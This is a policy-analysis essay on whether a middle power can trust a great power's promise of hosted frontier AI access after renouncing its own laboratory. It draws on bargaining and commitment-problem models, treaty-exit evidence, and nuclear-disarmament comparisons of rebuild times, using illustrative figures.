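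*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) calculates how large a shift in power must be for bargaining to break down. In its model, two states divide a benefit every year, neither can bind itself about later years, and each can use force to seize a lasting share, though fighting destroys part of the benefit. The declining state prefers to fight when the amount the other can take by force is about to rise by more than the two sides save by staying at peace. For patient states, if war would destroy 10% of the benefit, bargaining breaks down once the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy 20%, the threshold is 25 points.

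Giving up frontier AI most closely resembles a concession that itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use his improved position to press for more. Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

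Powell also considers the case where the parties can divide such concessions into small pieces. If each piece changes the balance only slightly, the states never fight, but the stronger one keeps asking for as much as the weaker one will just barely accept. If one piece changes the balance sharply, as a mountain pass might, the talks can collapse. An AI laboratory has some features of both cases. The example state could reduce the laboratory's budget gradually, but at some point a further cut would lose it the team that knows how to train a large model, which would weaken it far more than the previous cut did.

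The example state's alternative to accepting the offer is to keep its laboratory, not to go to war. A commitment problem would therefore prevent a deal that would have benefited both governments if the promise could have been trusted. Fearon points to one way out, in which the side that gains strength hands over or limits some of the sources of that strength. European powers did something similar when they let their rivals take compensating territory.

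### The repeated-dealing test

Fearon's gunslingers cannot rely on future dealings to enforce a promise, because a man shot in the back cannot retaliate. Losing hosted access would hurt the example state but not destroy it, so it could still respond, and the two governments will go on dealing with each other over trade, defense and much else. Whether that is enough to make the great power keep its promise depends on three quantities.

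- B is what the other side's cooperation is worth to the promisor each year.
- G is what the promisor gains, once, by breaking its promise.
- δ (delta) is the weight the promisor puts on next year compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year counts as 9 today.

A promisor that breaks its word collects G now and loses B in every later year. Next year's loss counts as B × δ, the year after's as B × δ², and so on. The whole series adds up to B × δ/(1 − δ), so the promisor does better by keeping its word if

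B × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ G.

At δ = 0.9, the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is 9. Suppose the United States could gain 40 by cutting off the example state, perhaps by demanding a trade concession to restore the service. Before the state gives up frontier AI, its cooperation is worth 10 a year to the United States. Future cooperation is then worth 90, so the United States does better by keeping the promise. After the laboratory closes, the state's cooperation is worth only 2 a year. Future cooperation is then worth 18, so the United States does better by breaking the promise.

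All these numbers are invented. The answer depends on the ratio of G to B, so their units do not matter and doubling both leaves it unchanged. It also depends on δ, which has a larger effect than one might expect. The table keeps G at 40.

| Weight on next year (δ) | Future cooperation if B = 10 | Future cooperation if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 23 (breaks) | 5 (breaks) |
| 0.80 | 40 (just holds) | 8 (breaks) |
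| 0.90 | 90 (holds) | 18 (breaks) |
| 0.95 | 190 (holds) | 38 (just breaks) |
| 0.97 | 323 (holds) | 65 (holds) |

A very patient promisor would keep its word even to a state with little left to offer, while an impatient one would break it even before the laboratory closed. At δ = 0.9, the promise fails once B falls below about 4.4, so it fails if B ends up at 2 or 3 but holds if B ends up at 6.

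So the example state should ask what else Washington needs from it. If it makes chips or chipmaking equipment, hosts military bases or buys a lot from American companies, its cooperation may still be worth 7 or 8 a year after the laboratory closes. A state whose only leverage was the laboratory is in a much worse position.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published a plan in its newsletter for middle powers that want to keep their leverage. The plan recommends that they build secure data centers with the leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access, use a lot of frontier AI so that a cut-off would cost the companies money, invest in those companies, support American foreign policy, and keep China available as a second supplier. Apart from the Chinese option, which gives the state an alternative, these steps would mainly raise B.

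Using more American AI would also raise G, though, because Washington could extract more by threatening to switch off models that the example state's hospitals and ministries relied on. If G rose from 40 to 60 as the state became dependent, B would have to stay at about 6.7 or more. Keeping G at 40 after renunciation is therefore an assumption that favors the promisor.

Forethought does not advise middle powers to develop frontier AI, because it thinks catching up with the United States would be very hard. If that is right, the example state's laboratory may have given it little leverage, and B would fall less when the laboratory closed. But Washington would then also have little reason to pay for the closure. A high payment is some evidence that the laboratory gave the state a lot of leverage over Washington, which the state will lose by closing it.

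The test also assumes that the two governments will keep dealing with each other indefinitely, whereas the example state's offer runs for ten years. If all cooperation ended with the agreement, the promisor would have less future cooperation to lose each year. Even with B at 10, it would start to gain from breaking the promise when five years remained, because those five years of cooperation would be worth only about 37 to it. The example state can foresee this and might begin to hold back earlier. A ten-year agreement is safer if it is tied to something that Washington will still want after the agreement ends.

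### When the government changes

The test assumes that the promisor is a single actor with settled preferences, but the United States elects a president every four years. Even if keeping the promise benefits the country, a new government may disagree about what the example state's cooperation is worth, or may have campaigned against the deal. If there is a 10% chance each year that a government reverses the promise, the promise has a 90% chance of surviving one year and a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of surviving two.

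| Chance of reversal each year | Survives five years | Survives ten years | Average full years kept, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 7.6 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 5.9 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3.6 |

A promise with a 95% chance of lasting through any given year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. An official's assurance that a reversal next year is very unlikely is therefore not enough for a state that needs ten years of access.

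Nobody has measured how often states break promises of AI access. Treaties offer a reassuring but imperfect comparison. Averell Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) counts 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010 and only 572 cases in which a state left on its own while other members stayed, fewer than one in a hundred over the whole period. But those figures leave out states that stopped complying without formally leaving, and many of the treaties asked little of their members. The Iran deal, a closer match for an access promise, lasted less than three years, and Washington cut off Fable 5 without having to leave any agreement.

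The risk is also probably higher when a new president takes office than in other years. Suppose the promise is quite safe within each presidency, but each new president has a one-in-three chance of reversing it. With two changes of president in ten years, it would have about a 44% chance of surviving. The signing date would then matter, because an agreement signed just after an inauguration has nearly four fairly safe years ahead, while one signed in a president's last months has almost none.

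The prospect of a reversal can also weaken the present government's reason to keep its promise, because if a successor may end the arrangement anyway, there is less future cooperation to protect. With a 10% yearly chance of reversal, the weight on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.81. Future cooperation at B = 10 is then worth about 43 instead of 90, barely more than the 40 the government would gain by breaking the promise. With a 20% chance it is worth about 26, so the promise fails even before the state has renounced anything.

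A reversal may not be permanent. Washington changed its mind in the recipients' favor on both the chip caps and nuclear cooperation with India. But the example state could not easily wait for that, because even a few months without hosted models could be very expensive.

### When AI itself changes the balance

This arithmetic doesn't assume that AI becomes much more powerful than it is now. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what happens if it does. They ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not use AI to threaten the rival's survival, even if AI gave it a "decisive strategic advantage," meaning enough power to get its way on everything indefinitely. They worry that a frightened rival would attack first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also applies Fearon's argument to this scenario and sees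 a significant risk of war.

A rival such as China is in a very different position from the example state, but both have to judge a promise by how its maker will behave after becoming much stronger. Patell and Guest describe two difficulties with this. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that the way the United States behaves today, when it needs allies and trading partners, is weak evidence of how it would behave if it needed neither. The other is that a penalty that looks serious now might be trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer.

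A state's intentions can change. Elections bring in new people, and the people already in office may want more as more becomes possible. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Standard models of signaling leave it out by assuming that a state is either restrained or aggressive and stays that way. Patell and Guest show that reassurance fails if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is greater than c/V, where c is what the other side would lose by fighting now and V is what it would lose if the stronger state later exploited its advantage.

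The same fraction applies to the example state if c is its loss from refusing the offer and V is its loss from being cut off after signing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these losses are 10 and 100. The state should then sign only if the chance of a cut-off is below 10%. A 5% yearly risk of reversal adds up to about a 40% risk over ten years, which is far too high. A state that cannot make the promise more reliable may still be able to reduce its loss from a breach. If a fallback such as downloaded open-weight models reduced that loss from 100 to 20, the state could accept a risk of up to 50%. The calculation is rough because it treats a cut-off in year nine as no better than one in year one.

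#### Why the usual signals weaken

A state can try to show that its promise is sincere by accepting a cost. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) distinguishes four ways of doing so, and Patell and Guest examine how well each would work if AI gave one state overwhelming power.

Tying hands means arranging to be penalized if, and only if, one breaks the promise. Leaders usually do this by making the promise in public, so that voters and foreign governments will hold it against them if they break it. The penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise, which could be enormous for a country with overwhelming power. If G in the repeated-dealing test were 4,000 instead of 40, B would have to be at least 444 a year. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners, particularly if the United States profited. Foreign governments punish by cooperating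 less in future, which matters little to a country that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still carry some penalty, because a country might prefer being admired to ruling by force, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

A promisor pays sunk costs up front and cannot recover them. The United States might, for example, spend $2 billion on a research institute in the example state. Such spending can ordinarily separate a sincere promisor from an insincere one, which would not think it worth the money. But when overwhelming power is at stake, the insincere promisor has even more to gain from being trusted than the sincere one, so it will pay too. Any price high enough to deter it would also deter the sincere one. Once spent, the money does not affect whether the promisor keeps its word. The example state should therefore welcome the institute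 as payment but not treat it as evidence of good faith.

Installment costs fall due later, whatever the promisor does in the meantime. Quek's example is an overseas military base, which a state pays for once to build and then every year to maintain. A promisor that expected to dominate the world would willingly pay the upkeep until it was ready to act. The payments also give it no reason to behave well, since it owes them either way. In practice, a promisor that was about to break its word might stop paying first, which would give the example state some warning.

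Reducible costs are paid up front, but the promisor can recover them by acting in a particular way later. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which partly pay for themselves if the state goes to war. A promise of restraint needs the opposite arrangement, in which the promisor recovers its money by keeping its word, as with a deposit held by a third party. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could help even when they were low. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because they do not depend on voters or foreign opinion. But a deposit that looks huge today might be trivial to a country enriched by AI, and a country strong enough to break the promise might be strong enough to take the deposit back.

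Patell and Guest also discuss locks that would make the promise impossible to break. These avoid the incentive problem but raise hard technical problems.

#### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest leave open the possibility that promises could work. They doubt that a decisive advantage will be technically possible, and they point out that a rival would also be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States was on course to get one, and whether the United States would want to use it. A rival that uncertain may need only enough reassurance to decide against starting a war, and several weak measures together might provide that. If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise has to last only until then.

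This reply is persuasive for the rival but less so for the example state, which has agreed not to catch up and would have to hope that China or someone else does. The example state also needs more reassurance than the rival. War with the United States would be ruinous, so a rival should tolerate quite a high chance of betrayal before it attacks. The example state would lose far less by declining an offer, so it should sign only if the chance of betrayal is much lower.

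The uncertainty helps the example state in one respect. If overwhelming power never arrives, the ordinary signals keep most of their force, and the state can concentrate on keeping B high and G low. But a promise can also fail in a world of ordinary AI, as in the worked example, where Washington breaks its word because the state's cooperation has lost most of its value.

### Whether broken promises cost a state later

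So far the test has counted only what the example state itself could withhold. If other governments also became less willing to deal with a promisor that broke its word, the promisor would lose much more from a breach, and even a promise to a weak state might be safe.

Research on alliances gives some support to this idea. Gibler (2008) found in *The Costs of Reneging* that a state's record of keeping its alliance commitments affects whether it forms new alliances and whether it gets into disputes. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012) argue in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* that governments weigh potential allies' reputations when they look for partners.

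Schmidt's study of treaty exits is a more direct test, because it separates governments that belonged to the abandoned treaty from those that did not. It covers the 222 occasions between 1945 and 2010 when a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty on its own. Schmidt compared the remaining members with similar states outside the treaty, and counted how many further treaties each joined that the leaver already belonged to. Over the next seven years, the remaining members joined 7.9% fewer of these treaties than the comparison would suggest. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. States outside the treaty did not change their behavior.

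Schmidt attributes the difference to direct experience, because members live with the consequences of a broken commitment to them while outsiders only hear about it. After the United States left the Iran deal, for instance, Australia's prime minister expressed regret but added that President Trump had said he would leave. The effect was larger when an exit drew more public attention. After exits from economic and security treaties, it spread to other subjects, so a breach of an AI access treaty could plausibly harm cooperation on, say, fisheries.

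This is good evidence that breaking commitments harms the state that does it, though the harm is fairly modest. Schmidt's numbers may understate it, because the data include exits from treaties that nobody cared about and miss states that simply stopped complying. Nearly all the exits also followed the treaty's own rules for leaving, and a sudden cut-off without notice would probably cause more anger. But counting treaties does not measure how much each one mattered, and only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. Schmidt therefore adds the case of France, which left the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966. The other members knew it was coming, but they still reacted angrily and tried to punish France.

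Some scholars doubt that reputation matters much. Schmidt cites one view that past behavior does not affect credibility at all, and another that states have separate reputations in separate fields, so a government can be unreliable on climate but trusted on defense. A third is that a state leaves a treaty because its interests have changed, which would have reduced cooperation anyway. Schmidt's results count against this third view, because members' cooperation did not fall before the exit.

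The more serious objection is unequal power. A government can punish a promise-breaker only if it can do without what the promise-breaker offers. Iran negotiated with Washington again in 2026 because it needed sanctions relief. A state with no AI laboratory and no second supplier would probably go back to Washington too, however badly it had been treated. If outsiders mostly ignore breaches and the victim has to keep dealing with the great power, breaking a promise to a single dependent state may do that power very little harm.

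The number and strength of the other signatories could change this. Suppose, with invented values again, that twenty other states signed the same treaty and that the cooperation of each was still worth 10 a year to the promisor. If all twenty reduced their cooperation by 7.9% for seven years after a breach, the promisor would lose about 74 at δ = 0.9, well above its gain of 40. If all twenty had also given up their laboratories and the cooperation of each was worth only 2 a year, it would lose about 15. Both figures assume that the others would treat a breach against one of them as a breach against all. Schmidt's data cannot confirm this because it covers only states that withdrew from the whole treaty. A weak state would therefore be safer signing alongside states that the promisor still needs than in a private deal or a treaty with only states like itself.

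## Estimating how long it would take to rebuild: AI compared with nuclear weapons

Losing hosted access would hurt the example state until it had a replacement. If the state could restart its own laboratory in six months rather than six years, breaking the promise would harm it much less, and the promisor would gain less by threatening to do so. Rebuild time is how long a renouncing state would need to reach the level it would have reached if it had never stopped. For AI, that level is well beyond where the state was when it signed.

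A government can estimate its rebuild time in four steps:

1. List everything the agreement would make it close, sell, delete or stop practicing.
2. Estimate how long it would need to restore each item, assuming that the promisor has just broken its word and will not help.
3. Work out which items it can restore at the same time and which have to wait for others. The longest chain sets the pace.
4. Add the distance the frontier has moved in the meantime, including during the rebuilding.

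Step 4 hardly matters for nuclear weapons, because a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city, but for AI it can matter more than the other three steps combined.

### What Ukraine would have to restore

*The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025) divides a nuclear weapons capability into fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), delivery vehicles, and the people and plants needed to produce them. Ukraine had a further problem in the early 1990s because it had nuclear weapons on its soil but not the codes to launch them.

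Taking control of those weapons would probably have been the quickest part. Time magazine reported in the early 1990s that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the codes within six months to a year. Western analysts thought it could gain full operational control in 12 to 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023). But control would not have given Ukraine a lasting deterrent. The researcher Mariana Budjeryn told Giacomo (2022), in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that the inherited intercontinental missiles had ranges of at least 10,000 kilometers, so they were suited to few targets in Russia. Ukraine also had no facilities to design or make replacement warheads.

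Fissile material would be the hardest item for Ukraine to obtain today. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Ukraine building a nuclear bomb?* (2022) explains that Ukraine gave up its last highly enriched uranium during the Obama administration and has no enrichment plant. Its power stations have produced a good deal of plutonium, but the plutonium makes up only about 1% of the highly radioactive spent fuel, and Ukraine has no plant to separate it. An enrichment or separation plant would take years to build.

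Some estimates are much shorter. In November 2024, The Times of London reported that a briefing paper prepared for Ukraine's defense ministry claimed the country could make a rudimentary plutonium bomb within months. Kyiv denied planning to build one, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kyiv denies Ukraine plans to develop nuclear weapons if US aid ceases* (2024). An expert interviewed in Meduza's *More exasperation than anything* (2024) was unsure whether months would be enough, but thought Ukraine could possibly separate nine kilograms of plutonium within a year, enough for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

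Robert Kelley, who spent over 35 years in the American nuclear weapons complex, gave longer estimates in the Kyiv Independent's *Will Ukraine develop its own nuclear weapons?* (2024). He thought Ukraine could make a primitive uranium bomb within five years, but would need five to ten years just to build a reactor for plutonium, and could not make a hydrogen bomb at all. CEPA's *Ukraine Can Go Nuclear* reports that Leonid Kuchma, who was president when Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum, thought a full production cycle, with delivery systems able to get past modern missile defenses, would take at least ten years in peacetime with full funding.

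Estimates of how long a state would need to rebuild a nuclear capability range from a few months to more than ten years, mostly because they concern different things. Building one crude device takes much less time than building an arsenal that can deter Russia. A state therefore has to decide what would count as having rebuilt before it can estimate how long rebuilding would take.

Delivery systems would be easier, since Ukraine's missile industry survived and now works mainly on space projects, though it would have to design or adapt a missile for nuclear use. Almost every estimate leaves out the larger difficulty of Russian interference. Jyri Lavikainen of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs told the Kyiv Independent that Russia would very probably bomb the facilities as soon as it found them. Ukraine's Western partners, on whose weapons it depends, would also press it to stop.

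### Know-how that fades when nobody uses it

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that nuclear weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. If a generation of designers retires without training successors, a state that wants the weapons again has to reinvent part of the work.

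"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws its best evidence from the Soviet bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium design. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Much of that time went into producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delay. But Britain, which had scientists who had worked on the American bomb itself, also took longer than the original project and produced a noticeably different design.

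The two sociologists caution in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that their findings don't rule out somebody building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. Tacit knowledge seems to matter most for weapons that have to be reliable, small or advanced.

The United States has tried to maintain its ability to test nuclear weapons without testing them, and has mostly failed. It last tested one in 1992, and from 1993 a presidential directive required the government to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months. The weapons laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) cites a 2021 Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, which found that the test teams had dispersed and much of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John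 Hopkins, a retired associate director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed." The paper also reports that when the government closed the Rocky Flats plant, which made the plutonium cores of warheads, officials estimated that moving the work elsewhere would take at least 12 years.

The example state might ask to keep a small standby team that does no frontier training. The American experience suggests that without real work to do, such a team would lose its skills even if it had a legal mandate and a large budget.

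### Making disarmament hard to reverse

States that negotiate disarmament usually want the other side to need a long time to rebuild. Mayhew and colleagues report broad agreement among experts that no nuclear disarmament is technically irreversible, because a state willing to bear the costs can always start again. *Practical steps against nuclear rearmament* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2011) therefore treats irreversibility as a scale of cost and difficulty. A state that only dismantles its warheads can rebuild them quickly. A state that also gives up its fissile material, and every plant that could make more, faces the most cost and difficulty.

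States have often agreed to measures that are easy to reverse. When North Korea disabled parts of its Yongbyon nuclear site, the aim was to delay a restart by only about a year. American and Russian negotiators never fully agreed on how to convert bombers to conventional use, because Russia worried that the United States could convert them back. One of the better results came from a 1993 agreement under which Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium into reactor fuel, which nobody can use in a weapon without enriching it again.

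The order of the steps also matters. If a state scraps its last warhead but keeps its stocks and plants, a new government that wants the weapons back a year later can rebuild quickly. Cliff and colleagues therefore advise getting rid of the stocks and plants before scrapping the last warhead.

Mayhew and colleagues add that the most reassuring measures also need the most intrusive and expensive inspections, which must continue. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, provided for inspections until ten years after the two sides had destroyed the missiles. Suspicions of cheating grew after the inspections stopped, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

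AI has no equivalent of diluted uranium. The example state could delete its models' weights in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could never be sure that no copy remained. South Africa opened its former weapons program to the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1990s, and the agency even recorded the destruction of the program's software. Mayhew and colleagues think this would be much harder today.

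### The parts of an AI laboratory

After a cut-off, the example state might have any of three goals. It might want a good model to use, which it could have within weeks by downloading open weights if it still had the chips to run them. It might want to train a model as good as its last one. Or it might want to return to its old position, about a year behind the leaders, the only one of the three that is a full rebuild.

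The best figures on rebuilding time are for data centers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around 4 months, and that the fastest planned for a site of about one gigawatt is 12 months. Finke uses the first figure to suggest how much notice a withdrawing state should give. But both figures are for experienced companies that had already arranged money, power and chips. The European Union announced its program for very large AI sites in February 2025 but did not open the tender until July 30, 2026, according to Brookings. A government starting from nothing could easily spend longer on procurement than on construction.

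Even if the example state kept its cluster of 27,500 accelerators, it would need many more chips to catch up, and the United States licenses their export. Brookings notes that Japan's Noetra cluster, which uses the same American chips, remains under American jurisdiction for this reason. If the United States had just cut off the example state's access to models, it would be unlikely to approve chip exports quickly. The alternatives are slow or small: a stockpile bought in advance, a domestic chip industry, or Chinese chips, which are in short supply.

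Staff leave quickly when a laboratory closes. Suppose the example state has 200 people with experience of training large models, and a quarter of those who remain leave the country or the field each year. It would have 150 after one year, about 113 after two and 47 after five. But AI engineers, unlike bomb designers, can practice elsewhere. Researchers who move to California will know more after three years than on the day the laboratory closed, and might come home for enough money. Their contracts would forbid them to bring company secrets, but they would still remember which approaches failed.

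Published methods take almost no effort to recover, because researchers only have to read them. What the leading companies keep secret is harder to replace, and much of it is probably what MacKenzie and Spinardi call tacit knowledge, such as knowing what to do when a training run goes wrong. A developer can recover part of it by imitation. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes how companies behind the frontier combine their own ideas with quick copying and with distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. But distillation requires access to the better model, which the example state would have lost.

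The wording of the ban affects how fast these skills fade. If it covers only training runs above a certain size, the laboratory could keep testing methods on small models. Finke notes that a limit on computing power would not stop improvements in algorithms and data. A research ban like Article VIII of Scher and colleagues' draft would end that testing.

The table gives estimates for the example state after two years without frontier training. Only the data center figure comes from a source, and the others are invented.

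| Part | If suppliers help | If the promisor obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute model to use | A few weeks | A few weeks, if the state has kept its chips |
| A larger data center | 12 months | 12 months or more |
| Chips to fill it | 6 months, during construction | Unknown |
| A core team | 9 months | 9 months |
| Skill from practice runs | 12 months after the team is in place | The same, if there are chips |

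In the middle column, the longest chain of steps is the team and the practice runs, at 21 months. Building the data center faster would not shorten the rebuild, because it would already be ready before anyone could use it well. In the right-hand column, the total rebuild time is unknown because the time needed to get chips is unknown. The official who grants the chip licences works for the government that broke the promise.

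### How far the frontier moves in the meantime

Let g be the factor by which the frontier's effective training compute grows each year. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more calculation, so a run that uses its FLOP twice as efficiently counts double. A state that stops for T years has to make up a factor of g^T, on top of the gap it already had.

The best measured value for g is Epoch AI's fivefold yearly growth in training compute, which doesn't include improvements in methods. If we assume, for illustration, that methods also become three times as efficient each year, g would be 15. A rebuilding state that could read about all those methods would face a factor of 5, while one that could learn none of them would face 15. The other two rows use Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time for the largest data center and Abecassis and colleagues' cost projection.

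| What grows | Factor a year | 1 year off | 2 years off | 5 years off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the leading training run (projected) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6 | 88 |
| Size of the largest data center | 3.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 380 |
| Training compute | 5 | 5 | 25 | 3,125 |
| Compute and secret methods (assumed) | 15 | 15 | 225 | about 760,000 |

The last column is a calculation that assumes the trends continue for five years, not a forecast. They may slow long before then, if only because they are expensive to sustain.

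The third row shows what the example state would need. If the frontier at signing is the largest known training run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a laboratory one year behind would be training with about 10^26 FLOP. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, it could finish such a run in three months with about 13,000 chips. To be one year behind again after stopping for one year, it would need about 64,000 chips. After two years it would need about 320,000, and after five years 40 million, more than 20 times what any developer had at the end of 2025. If each of the state's Rubin chips does the work of five H100s, its cluster would still be large enough after one year, but after two it would have less than half the chips it needed.

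The frontier also keeps advancing while the laboratory rebuilds. After two years off and 21 months of rebuilding, the leading training runs would be about 420 times larger than at signing, and about 2,100 times larger than any the laboratory had done itself.

The state can catch up only if its training compute grows faster than the leaders'. If its compute grew tenfold a year and theirs fivefold, the gap would halve each year, and the state would need about 2.3 years to make up for each year it had paused. A two-year pause would take between four and five years to make up, and a five-year pause nearly twelve.

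China's record suggests that these multiples overstate the problem. By Epoch AI's figures, America's roughly sevenfold lead in AI compute should be worth about 15 months at fivefold annual growth, yet Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average. The comparison is rough, because total computing power is not the same as the size of one training run. But it fits the view that followers can save a lot of compute by copying what has already worked. The example state would also be a follower, though without China's engineers or its huge home market.

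### Whether AI restraint is easier to undo than disarmament

In principle, a state could resume AI development much more easily than it could rebuild a nuclear arsenal. Chips have civil uses, so a state that has given up frontier AI can own thousands of them openly, whereas a plant for separating plutonium is suspicious in itself. Ritchie notes that a state with a mature civil nuclear industry could likewise reverse disarmament more easily than one without. But a power station cannot make a weapon by itself, while a computing cluster that runs hospital models could start a training run the next day. AI methods also spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and a copy of a model's weights is small enough to carry by hand.

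The example state could also start from a finished model published by a Chinese company instead of its own two-year-old model. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because no country publicly releases finished warheads for others to improve.

A state can start late on nuclear weapons and still succeed. If it built its first bomb in 2026, it would have a cruder version of what the existing nuclear states have, which could be enough to deter an invasion. A model equal to the frontier of 2024 would give its owner far less in 2026, because others have better ones.

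A state rebuilding nuclear weapons could also get the parts and materials it needs more easily than one rebuilding frontier AI. Ukraine has its own uranium deposits and Soviet-era industries, and several countries have built enrichment plants in secret. Only a handful of states could make a leading AI chip, even openly.

The third argument concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Leading companies already use their own models to write code and help with experiments. If this makes their research faster, g rises each year, and a state that has stopped falls behind at a growing rate. Suppose g starts at 5 and rises by a fifth every year. After five years, the state would be behind by a factor of about 19,000, compared with 3,125 if g stayed at 5. A cut-off would also take away the AI that could have helped the example state to rebuild.

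The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The gap in spending is growing fast. Brookings reported in September that five American companies were expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, while the European program aims to raise about 30 billion euros in public and private money over several years. But the gap in results has been shrinking, as the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests of open Chinese models showed, so no runaway lead has appeared among released models.

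A widening lead might not appear first in public comparisons, however, because a company could keep its best model to itself, use it for research, and pull far ahead while those comparisons stayed the same. Experts whom Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance helped convene in June 2026 treated it as an open question whether a few laboratories will pull ahead or open models will stay competitive. A government about to sign a ten-year agreement has to allow for either outcome.

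On balance, a state could restart AI work more easily than a bomb program, but it would find it harder to regain its former position. The ease of restarting offers some reassurance to a state that needs only adequate models, but not to one that expects to depend on the best models for its defense.

### Whether a state that could never lead gives up much

Leicht argues that states outside the United States and China are exceedingly unlikely to reach the frontier. They lack the capital, energy, chips and talent, and even their most ambitious projects would only match the capacity America had a year earlier. Looking for a new technique that needs less computing power does not help much, because that search also benefits from scale. Leicht thinks national projects are dangerous partly because they fail slowly. A minister who has spent a few hundred million on one will be tempted to wait another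 year before admitting it has failed.

If that is right, a promisor could argue that the example state is seeking compensation for progress it would never have made. The formula can test this argument if it compares a renouncing state with where that state would otherwise have been. The training growth the state loses then depends on its own growth rate, not the leaders'. Suppose the laboratory's compute would have tripled every year while the frontier grew fivefold. After five years it would have been about 2.6 years behind anyway, instead of the one year it would have been had it kept pace. If it stops, it will be six years behind. By renouncing, it therefore loses about 3.4 years of progress, not five.

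| Laboratory's own growth if it continued | Years behind after five years if it continued | Years behind if it stopped | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 years |
| Threefold a year | 2.6 | 6.0 | 3.4 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.3 years |

The objection is strong for a state whose program was barely growing and weaker for one, like South Korea, that is increasing its spending.

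A laboratory can also be valuable without leading. Leicht suggests that middle powers keep a developer somewhat behind the frontier among their close allies, as a fallback if exporters cut them off entirely, and names France's Mistral as a possible example. This supports relying on an ally's laboratory, but not doing without one altogether. The Stanford workshop memo adds that domestic capability may increasingly deter a cut-off. A supplier has less reason to threaten a customer that could manage without it, even poorly.

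The example state would therefore give up a mediocre substitute for American models and the ability to improve it. The value of both depends on how likely a cut-off is. If American access were certain to last, the laboratory would be nearly a waste of money, and the state could sell it for little. If a cut-off were likely, a model one year behind would be worth far more than the laboratory would fetch in peacetime, and no sensible government would sell the laboratory for a small payment.

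### Short rebuild times and what restraint is worth

The example state would want the shortest possible rebuild time. It might ask to keep its cluster, a team of sixty doing permitted work, and sealed copies of its last models. With these it might restart in six months instead of 21. But the shorter the rebuild time, the less other governments would gain from the renunciation. A state that could return to frontier training in six months would only have paused its program, and its neighbors would have to plan for the possibility that it would resume.

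Nuclear strategists have also argued over how the ability to rebuild affects disarmament. Cliff and colleagues describe the writer Jonathan Schell's case for "weaponless deterrence", in which former nuclear states would keep the knowledge, and in one version even the factories, to rebuild quickly. No state would then gain much by cheating, because the others could soon rebuild too. A state that knew it could rebuild might also be more willing to disarm.

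The US National Academy of Sciences saw an advantage in a standby capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons, since it would give states less reason to hide a few real ones. It also warned that legal weapons work would make illegal work harder to detect, and that in a crisis everyone might rush to rearm at once. James Acton and George Perkovich, two nuclear policy scholars, doubted that states could keep good people in standby programs for long, and noted that an enemy might bomb the programs.

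The warning about cheating applies even more strongly to AI, since permitted work on a cluster looks a lot like forbidden work. The danger of a rush is probably smaller for a state like this one. One more laboratory restarting would not alarm the United States and China much if they are still developing frontier AI, though it would alarm them a great deal if both have stopped.

Schell's argument also assumes that every side can rebuild at about the same speed, but in the example, Washington made the promise and never stopped developing frontier AI. The state could not deter Washington by threatening to race it, and could only limit how much a cut-off would hurt.

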